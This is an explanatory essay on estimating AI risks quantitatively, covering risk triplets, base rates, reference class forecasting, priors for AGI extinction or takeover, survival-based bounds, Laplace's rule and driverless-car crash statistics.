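# Estimating risks from new AI systems with base rates and explicit models

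## What it takes to put a number on a risk from AI

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating how often an activity or technology will cause harm and how severe the harm will be. The nuclear and aerospace industries developed its methods in the mid-twentieth century, and chemical companies, banks and insurers now use versions of them. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply them to AI, mainly to large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. The harms researchers try to estimate include cyberattacks and biological weapons that these systems make easier, and accidents in which people lose control of the system.

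*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available evidence into historical records, experiments and tests, and expert judgement, and finds drawbacks in all three. The need for a method is pressing in 2026 because lawmakers in the European Union and California have called on AI developers to assess their systems' most serious risks, but neither lawmakers nor specialists have agreed on how to do it. Developers also replace their systems so fast that evidence about one version can be out of date before anyone has gathered much of it.

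### Three questions and a formula

Much of the field works from a definition that two engineers published in 1981. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers for any one scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), where s is the scenario, p its probability and x its consequence. The risk is the whole list:

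R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

No such list is complete, and critics of an early reactor study had already raised the problem of accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category and giving it a probability too, starting from the fact that nothing in that category has happened so far.

To fill in a line of the list, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply three terms:

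risk = frequency of initiating events × probability that the chain completes × harm

An initiating event is the event that starts the trouble, such as a pipe breaking or a criminal launching an attack. The chain is the series of steps that must follow before anyone is harmed.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Twenty criminal groups use an AI system to attack hospitals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each group makes ten attempts a year, so there are 200 initiating events a year. One attempt in five gets into the hospital's network. A quarter of those reach the patient records, and 40 percent of those lock the records before the staff notice. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.02, which gives an expected four successful attacks a year. If each costs $3 million, the risk is $12 million a year.

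*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that assessors fix a time interval, typically one year, to keep their estimates bounded and consistent. A frequency, such as four events a year, must then be converted to a probability. If events arrive independently at a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is about 98 percent for a rate of four.

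The 0.25 and the 0.4 in the example are conditional probabilities, meaning each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. Multiplying gives the right answer only with conditional probabilities. Suppose half the groups are skilled and get past each of two barriers half the time, while the other half get past each barrier one time in ten. Across all groups, the average pass rate for each barrier is 0.3, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.09. But the real success rate is the average of 0.25 and 0.01, which is 0.13, because the groups that clear one barrier are mostly the skilled ones. Murray and colleagues condition each step on the steps before it. They do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, though they acknowledge that easier attacks could tempt more people to try.

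The $12 million is an absolute risk, which includes extortion that would happen without AI. Suppose that without the AI system the same groups would make six attempts each and get in one time in ten, with everything else unchanged. That gives 120 attempts, 1.2 successes and $3.6 million a year. The added risk, or marginal risk, is the difference of $8.4 million. A developer deciding whether to release the system needs the added risk, while a hospital setting its security budget needs the absolute risk. Jackson and colleagues warn that the comparison will get harder to make, since attackers are taking up AI in ways that outsiders cannot see, and there may soon be few attacks without AI to use as a baseline. Accidents in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline, because they cannot happen without AI.

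Engineering textbooks, such as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, call the product of probability and damage an expected value. Kaplan and Garrick distrusted this product as a summary of risk because it treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing a trillion dollars the same as a certain loss of a million. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and they wanted a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage.

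### A dangerous capability is a hazard

Kaplan and Garrick also separated risk from hazard, which is a source of possible harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat carries a much greater risk than crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. In their notation, a hazard is the list of scenarios and consequences without the probabilities.

AI developers routinely test new systems for dangerous capabilities, for instance with Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A high score on such a test identifies a hazard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model and objects to using them as its output. In the hospital example, if an AI system were so good at hacking that every attempt got into the network, the chain would complete one time in ten and the risk would rise to $60 million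 a year. If the hospitals also kept offline copies of their records, so that only one successful attack in twenty did the full $3 million of damage and the rest did none, the system's test score would be the same but the risk would fall to $3 million a year, less than at the start.

Developers' published safety policies mostly tie safeguards to capability levels. Murray and colleagues argue that a developer who has never measured the risk cannot show how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. They are right about this, but a developer can test capabilities cheaply before release, while estimating risk requires partly guessing how many criminals will attempt a given crime next year.

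### One question, three routes

An insurer or a minister might ask how likely it is that an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause at least a billion dollars of damage next year.

An assessor can start with a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred per unit of exposure (here, per year). The reference class is the set of past cases the assessor considers similar enough to use in calculating that rate. Tom Johansmeyer, who used to run a firm that calculates insured losses from catastrophes, compiled a list of cyber events since 1998 that struck many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars. He found 21 in 25 years, 19 of which cost at least $1 billion. Those 19 events average 0.76 a year, which by the formula above gives a 53 percent chance of at least one in any given year. But the formula assumes that events occur independently, and these came in clusters. All 21 occurred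 in 11 of the 25 years, so at most 44 percent of the years had a billion-dollar event.

The estimated rate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Johansmeyer left out attacks on a single company, such as the $1.4 billion breach at the credit bureau Equifax. The same rule would probably exclude the 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which Atlas Magazine puts at $2.2 billion. Counting such cases would raise the rate. A follow-up article, The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, adds four events since May 2023, but one of them, the CrowdStrike outage, was not an attack. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) counts 24 events in all. He concedes that many of the loss figures behind his original list come from news sites and corporate blogs that give no method. The larger problem is that about 93 percent of the losses on that list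 date from 1998 to 2008, long before criminals had language models. The count supplies a rate for big cyber events in general, and the assessor still has to judge how AI affects it.

An explicit model is a written chain of causes with a number attached to each part. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models, each for a different kind of attack, from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. As an invented example for the billion-dollar question, suppose that ten groups can mount an attack on this scale, each tries five times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and one success in ten costs more than a billion dollars. Multiplying these numbers gives an expected 0.1 such attacks a year, or a chance of just under 10 percent of at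 least one. A critic who believes that there are thirty such groups can change that one number and get 26 percent, and both sides can then see that they disagree only about the number of groups.

In seven of the nine real models, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They also favoured attacks that were already common when choosing scenarios, so a new kind of attack could fall outside all nine.

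The remaining method is to extend a trend. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry research body, reports that the median annual loss from a security breach rose 15-fold in 15 years, from $190,000 to nearly $3 million. That is about 20 percent a year, and another year of the same growth would bring the median to about $3.6 million. This may be quite a good forecast of next year's median, but a billion-dollar loss is nearly three hundred times larger, so the forecast doesn't help estimate the risk of one. Even the worst tenth of loss events in 2024 averaged only a little over $28 million. According to The Loop's article, the catastrophes themselves are getting smaller, though seemingly more frequent. An analyst can therefore make the danger appear to grow or shrink by choosing which series to extend.

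The 53 percent and 10 percent figures are compatible because the first covers all large cyber events and the second covers only a hypothetical AI-enabled kind. In practice, assessors also combine base rates with explicit models. Murray and colleagues take much of their baseline, the risk without AI, from historical rates and use their model to estimate what AI adds.

### Chance, ignorance and two kinds of average

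Even if the hospitals' true rate were known to be exactly four successful attacks a year, about one year in eleven would bring one attack or none, and about one in nine would bring seven or more. This chance variation is called aleatory uncertainty. In reality, nobody would know whether the true rate was four, 0.4 or forty. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Better evidence reduces it, but the number of attacks would still vary by chance from year to year.

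Kaplan and Garrick called the two ideas *frequency* and *probability*. Frequency is the measurable result of repeated trials, and probability is a degree of confidence. To give probability a fixed meaning, they used a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence anyone would have in drawing number 632 or lower. Probability in this sense can apply to something that has never happened, and *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a mission to Mars. For anything that repeats, or that one can imagine repeating, Kaplan recommends spreading probability over the possible frequencies. For the hospitals, an assessor might put 20 percent on a rate near 0.4 a year, 60 percent on 4 and 20 percent on 40.

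Touzet and colleagues judge that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from lack of knowledge. There is little history to consult, and outside researchers often cannot examine the systems. Developers fit billions of numerical settings to data rather than designing each part, so even they have no design from which to predict what a system will do. Murray and colleagues represent this lack of knowledge with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times to produce a distribution for the result. Their draws cover the experts' uncertainty about averages but not the variation from one attack to the next, and they accept that they probably underestimate the total damage when a few enormous events cause most of it.

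Wide uncertainty also widens the gap between the median and the mean. Suppose three equally credible experts put the yearly chance of some disaster at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 30, and nearly all of it comes from the most worried expert. Someone who gives the three equal weight and wants a single probability to act on should use the mean, even though it is far from the middle estimate. The same applies to estimates of losses. In a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), with σ the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If an assessor is 90 percent sure that the loss is within a factor of ten of the median, the mean is 2.7 times the median. If the range is a factor of a hundred either way, the mean is 50 times the median.

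The mean loss for the 21 events on Johansmeyer's list is $14.8 billion, but only 8 of them exceed it. Two computer worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for $131.8 billion of the $310.4 billion total, and without them the mean falls to $9.4 billion. NotPetya, the 2017 attack that people often call the most costly in history, caused $11.9 billion in losses, which is below the mean for all 21 events.

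### What makes an AI system novel

Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a cooling system fails and arrange them in fault trees, which show how failures combine, and event trees, which show what follows from them. Nobody can do that for a language model, because the same system drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about viruses. Jackson and colleagues list this open-ended range of abilities among the features that distinguish AI from the technologies risk assessment was made for. Much of the probability may therefore belong in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" line, which covers scenarios nobody has described.

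Developers also release new versions of AI systems every few months, and an improvement can suddenly shift the probabilities. The most thorough tests are affected most. Murray and colleagues note that studies of uplift (how much using an AI system increases a person's success at a task) are expensive, apply to one system and go out of date quickly.

The outcome also depends on people, both ordinary users and adversaries. Adversaries adapt, which makes their success rate harder to measure than the failure rate of a corroded valve. For example, a criminal looks for the worst-defended hospital and moves on to another when that one improves its defences.

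There is no record of the harms that worry people most. The MIRI essay contrasts safety engineers, who usually have years or decades of failure data, with AI companies, which have benchmarks. This lack of data matters more for some harms than for others. Cybercrime has a long history, and the unknown is how much AI changes its rate. The lack of biological attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on their recent rate. No catastrophe has yet come from losing control of an AI system, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low, because capable systems have existed for only a short time and the next one will differ from all of them.

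## Estimates from comparable events in history

Reference class forecasting uses the record of similar projects or events to predict how a new one will turn out. It grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found in the 1970s that people tend to underestimate the cost, duration and risks of what they plan. Planners usually take an inside view, studying the details of their own case, and neglect the outside view, which is how often similar ventures ran late, cost too much or failed.

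### Forecasting from past projects

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman's life. Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum for a new subject. Each member wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

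Flyvbjerg, who studies why large construction projects cost more than planned, turned the idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for its members to resemble the new project.
2. Collect the outcomes of those projects into a probability distribution.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. This usually means moving the planners' estimate towards the class average and widening their range. Planners may claim to be better than average only if they have evidence for it.

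For roads, he used 172 completed projects. Four in five had gone over budget by 32 percent or less, so a government that accepts a one-in-five chance of overspending on a £100 million road should set aside £132 million. For railways, the same risk meant adding 57 percent to the estimate. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the railway figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added a quarter for contingencies, which made about £320 million. Adding 57 percent to the base cost gave £400 million. A budget with a 50 percent chance of being enough came to £357 million, so by the record of past railways the promoters were more likely than not to overspend.

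*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) reports that planners in the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland have also adopted the method. It suits construction because many railways and roads already exist and their builders kept accounts. Flyvbjerg concedes that past projects may not predict an outcome more extreme than any on record, and that comparable cases are harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Both problems would affect estimates of the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

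### Six reference classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied the method to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system more capable than people in general. He was the first to do so, as far as he knew. He wanted priors, meaning probabilities to start from before considering specific arguments about AI, for AI causing human extinction by 2070 and for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control. He called the second outcome takeover, but it includes futures in which people are better off.

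He used six broad reference classes. The percentages below are the arithmetic means of his estimates for the first fifty years.

| Reference class | What he counted | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Extinctions and resource use after humans, other primates or invasive mammals appeared | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risks from asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and nuclear war | 0.005% | – |
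| Governments and corporations | Their shares of spending, jobs and assets | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | How many dangerous-looking inventions caused extinction, and how many promising ones transformed the world | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems to date | Recorded accidents, and work that AI could automate | 0.07% | 31% |
| Product defects | Recalls and safety problems of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | – |

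Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to newly capable species. People who worry about AGI often compare humanity's future to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. He reasoned that if the general arguments about intelligence and the pursuit of resources are right, they should also hold for intelligent animals. He gave the next most weight to known extinction threats, because the case that AGI could end humanity rests on arguments, and this class covers other things that people have argued could end humanity. He expected estimates from this class to be too low, though, because an AGI, unlike an asteroid, might have goals.

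The other classes got much less weight. Recorded AI accidents had killed so few people that the curves he fitted to the death counts failed every statistical test, and he had to extrapolate those curves to eight billion deaths.

He averaged the classes in two ways. For extinction, the weighted arithmetic mean was 3.75 percent and the weighted geometric mean, which in effect averages orders of magnitude, was 0.032 percent. (The geometric mean of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 is about 1 in 100, while the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 20.) The choice of average changes the extinction estimate more than a hundredfold, even with the same data and weights. For control of resources, the two means were 16 and 26 percent.

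Freitas-Groff also gives ranges around these averages, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction and from 5 to 60 percent for control. He says the ends of these ranges come from different ways of reading and combining the classes, but he does not show a calculation for them. Some of the figures also look like mistakes. The geometric mean for control is 0.8 percent over ten years and 3.3 percent over the long run, so the fifty-year figure should fall between them, but it is 26 percent. The 31 percent figure for AI's share of the economy is lower than all seven estimates listed under it, the smallest of which is 52 percent. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic.

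He concluded that a serious risk from AGI is not far-fetched, but that most of the reference classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%. He was surprised to find AI control of resources so much more likely than extinction.

### One class, recomputed

About half of all megafauna species, such as mammoths and giant sloths, went extinct soon after humans arrived. If AGI would affect humans as humans affected these animals, the prior probability of human extinction is about 50 percent.

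But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other ape that had driven a species to extinction. Averaged over all eight, the figure is 50 ÷ 8 = 6.25 percent. Averaged over the roughly 450 species of primate, it is 50 ÷ 450 = 0.11 percent. The result also changes if we count genera (groups of closely related species) instead of species. Two-thirds of megafauna genera disappeared, and dividing that by the four genera of great apes gives 17 percent, which happens to be close to the top of his range.

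These answers all come from the same fossils, and we can't learn from them whether AGI would be more like a human or a typical primate. Dividing by 450 treats AGI as a random draw from the primates, most of which are monkeys and lemurs. This is hard to defend, because AGI is by definition more capable than humans. But if the class includes only humans, the estimate depends on a single case.

The damage also depends on how suddenly the newcomer arrives. Humans wiped out 62 to 80 percent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they appeared suddenly, but only 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia. Because a new species does little damage in its first fifty years, Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast an AGI would act. If it acts at the pace of a biological species, the estimates based on humans fall to zero. He also tried measuring time by the amount of computation performed,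 so that an AGI could get through the equivalent of human history in fifty years, and those estimates did not change. He gave weight to both approaches.

Estimates based on earlier inventions also depend on how the cases are counted. Freitas-Groff listed inventions that people at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity, though none did. After n harmless cases, his formula, a relative of Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next case is fatal at 1/(2n + 2). His fifty-year results are 5 percent, which corresponds to 9 broad categories of invention, and 0.6 percent, which corresponds to 81 separate inventions. An assessor who counts gunpowder and dynamite as two inventions instead of one kind of explosive therefore gets a lower risk estimate from the same history.

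### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes, the frequency of the outcome differs between them, and nothing about the event itself shows which one to use. Even construction has borderline cases. Flyvbjerg groups guided buses on wheels with roads and guided buses on tracks with railways. At the same level of caution, a £100 million scheme needs a budget of £132 million if the buses run on wheels and £157 million if they run on tracks.

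Narrowing the reference class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them. The narrowest possible class contains only the new case, which has no outcome yet. Flyvbjerg could use statistical tests to check that the projects in a category carried similar risks, but nobody can run such a test for AGI because no AGI has existed.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, finds versions of this problem in all the main accounts of probability, including those that define it as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Some accounts do escape it, but he contends that they leave it unclear why anyone should use probability to guide their actions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that the hard part is working out which facts about the world should constrain a person's degree of belief. Someone who calls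 a 4 percent prior a personal judgement therefore still has to explain why they compared AGI with mammals and not with something else.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem when there are many predictions to make, but cannot solve it for an individual prediction. An insurer with a hundred thousand drivers can try several ways of grouping them and keep the one that best predicts their accidents. A government deciding whether to allow the first AGI cannot do this, because it has only one case and must decide before it knows the outcome.

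Researchers who use the same method can still reach very different estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates of the likelihood of catastrophes. In one case, two sets of researchers estimated the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection escapes, but their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

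### The dispute over the "outside view"

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson proposed taking an outside view of advanced AI by comparing it with earlier jumps in economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AGI could kill everyone, objected in a post called "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter" that people use this style of argument to end a discussion. If a base rate is supposed to override detailed reasoning even when the base rate seems wrong, someone who has picked one can dismiss any detailed objection. A related complaint is that the debate turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with its own preferred reference class.

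Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, observed in his 2021 post "Taboo 'Outside View'" that people had stretched the term "outside view" to cover analogies, trend lines and deference to experts, as well as reference classes. He suggested that they name the method they are using, since evidence for one does not automatically support the others. This criticism applies to much of Freitas-Groff's exercise. He counts car recalls, which are repeated events, but his comparison with apes is an analogy, and his figures for AI's share of the economy come from extending a trend. The success of reference class forecasting with railways is good evidence for counting the outcomes of similar projects, but much weaker evidence for comparing an AI system with a new species.

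Freitas-Groff replies that reference classes should start a discussion and that nobody has to choose only one. An assessor can give more weight to the more plausible classes. Comparing them also shows what an opinion depends on. For example, it is hard to reach a prior for extinction well above 50% without relying on the megafauna extinctions that humans caused.

Arguments specific to AI can then move the prior. Suppose someone starts at 4 percent, or odds of 1 to 24, and hears an argument that is five times as likely to look convincing if AGI will cause extinction as if it won't. The odds become 5 to 24, or about 17 percent. Starting from 0.03 percent, the same argument would raise the probability to only 0.15 percent, so the choice of prior still matters a great deal after accounting for the argument.

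Weighting works, but choosing the weights requires judgement. With only two classes, newly capable species at 6.7 percent and known extinction threats at 0.005 percent, equal weights give an arithmetic mean of 3.3 percent and a geometric mean of 0.2 percent. Putting one-tenth of the weight on species lowers the arithmetic mean to 0.7 percent. The arithmetic mean is the one to act on, as it is when experts disagree, so Freitas-Groff's own weights support a prior nearer 4 percent than 0.03 percent. Those weights are his opinion, and there is no record of past AGIs to check them against.

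### What human survival shows

Human extinction has never happened, but how long humans have survived is evidence about its likelihood. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this evidence to put an upper limit on the total risk from natural causes, including undiscovered ones. They assumed a constant extinction rate of μ a year, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower still. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, which would lower the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000.

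One objection is that people could only have found a record of survival. Catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from existing today cannot appear in our history, however common they are. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Beard and colleagues consider it a general weakness of estimates from historical frequencies. If the objection is right, 200,000 years of survival might reflect luck more than low risk.

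Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species needs to develop science. Suppose a species typically lasts only 1,000 years but needs a million years to develop science. Very few species would develop science before going extinct, and those that did would have taken only about 1,000 years. Their history would therefore be much shorter than ours. In the simplest model, correcting for the effect raises the one-in-a-million limit by a factor of only about 1.2 and the one-in-ten limit by a factor of less than two.

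The correction fails if a species always needs nearly 200,000 years to develop science. Every species able to ask about its risk would then have a long record of survival, however high the risk, and we could learn almost nothing from that record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This suggests that human development could have been faster.

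People also disagree about a more basic question, which is whether they should set their own survival aside at all. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. He would not be alive to notice if they had hit, but he still has good reason to suspect that the shooters missed on purpose. Now suppose that a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million and one of 1 in 10,000 seem equally likely at first. The chance of surviving 200,000 years is 82 percent under the lower risk and about 2 in a billion under the higher one. Someone who counts survival as evidence, as the prisoner does, will all but rule out the higher risk, while someone who treats it only as a precondition for asking the question will still consider the two risks equally likely. Leslie's example supports the first view.

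Evidence from other species depends much less on this argument, because people could exist today whether or not a given mammal had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that mammal species in the fossil record went extinct at rates of up to about 1.8 per million years, and that there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Both rates are well below their limit of 1 in 87,000 a year.

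The limit applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and AI. It can still help estimate natural risks that modern life has made worse. For instance, anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14-fold.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that new technologies pose a much higher risk of extinction than natural causes do. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his estimate implies a risk of at least 1 in 3,000 in that year alone, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. A short record of survival does little to rule out a risk of that size.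 Chatbots based on large language models came into wide use about four years ago. Applied to four years of survival, the one-in-ten test excludes only a yearly extinction risk above 44 percent.

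## Operating records, near misses and the absence of accidents

A four-year record contains only four yearly trials, so engineers can often estimate risk better by counting individual uses of a machine instead of years. A system that has run thousands of times without an accident probably has a low accident rate, if later runs resemble the earlier ones.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, 1,000 times, and it never does anything harmful. Dividing 0 failures by 1,000 runs gives a failure rate of zero, but nobody should conclude that the agent will never fail. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better estimate in the eighteenth century. He started by treating every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ,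 so after a clean record each possible rate gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The average rate under these weights is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The same calculation for s failures in n runs gives (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. It amounts to adding two imaginary runs, one of which failed. For the agent, the estimate is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1 percent. The formula that Freitas-Groff applied to past inventions differs only in adding one imaginary trial and half a failure.

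Laplace's rule gives a best estimate, but someone deciding whether to release the agent may want an upper limit. One such limit is the failure rate p at which the agent would still have a 5 percent chance of completing n runs without a failure. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95 percent upper limit is 0.3 percent. If customers then ran the agent a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 failures a day.

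Both rules assume that the runs are independent and similar to future runs. A thousand repetitions of one easy task provide little evidence about a hard one. The same caution applies to rates of unwanted behaviour that developers measure in tests.

Laplace's assumptions also imply that the probability of n clean runs being followed by another n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half for large n. The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about operating time in their 1993 paper *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Without other evidence, a program that has run for a year without failing has about a 50 percent chance of running another year without failing.

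### The cost of proving that failures are rare

By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. The aviation target for the worst failures is one in a billion flight hours, and showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of testing on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running side by side. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

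They also considered two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, but they also require too much testing. The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that one can take over when another fails. If one version fails once in 10,000 hours and another once in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But different teams can make the same mistakes, and testing whether such rare failures are independent would take as long as testing the whole system. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that anyone can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability.

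Driverless cars have a less demanding target because human drivers have many accidents. About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years, according to a passage from the report that Smith (2018) sent to a mailing list of safety engineers in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. By the same statistics, one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

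*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the same mailing list, objected that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before they put a car on the road, so they start with some confidence that it is safe. Suppose they are 90 percent confident that a new car is ten times safer than a human driver, and see a 10 percent chance that it is ten times more dangerous. After 30 million miles without a death, their confidence should rise to 99.6 percent. If the alternative is that the car is only twice as dangerous, their confidence should rise to only about 94 percent, because such a car would more likely than not drive that far without a death. The post accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the conclusion depends heavily on the initial confidence.

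### What counts as a trial

An event that has never happened and whose causes are changing has no unit as obvious as miles are for cars. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked on this problem in *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). He was estimating when researchers would first build AGI, but his method applies equally to a first catastrophe.

AI became a field of research in 1956. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in that first year, which is absurdly high. Davidson instead let the assessor choose the probability for the first trial, using weak evidence such as how often ambitious research fields achieve their main goals. If that probability is 1/N and the first n trials fail, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). With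 N = 300 and no AGI in the 65 years to 2020, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is about 4 percent.

Davidson also counted trials by the growth of research effort and computing power. Both were growing fast, so the same sixteen years contained many more trials, which raised the probability. His central estimate was about 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

The choice of unit matters just as much when estimating the chance of a first AI catastrophe. Suppose the first trial has a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. If a trial is a year, then after four years without a catastrophe the chance in the next year is 1 in 104, or just under 1 percent. If a trial is the release of a major AI system, with 40 releases so far and 20 more next year, the chance next year is almost 13 percent. A single release is arguably less dangerous than a whole year, so an assessor might start at 1 in 1,000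 instead, which lowers the answer to 1.9 percent. The answer then depends largely on the assessor's starting number, and the four years without a catastrophe only moved the yearly estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 104.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are AI systems that people have used enough to calculate a base rate. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a taxi service in several American cities and publishes the distance its cars travel with nobody in the driver's seat. In a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million of these miles, driven up to January 2025, with human driving matched by location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury.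 The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The rate of those with a reported injury was 96 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent).

An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas. It excluded freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars.

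| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
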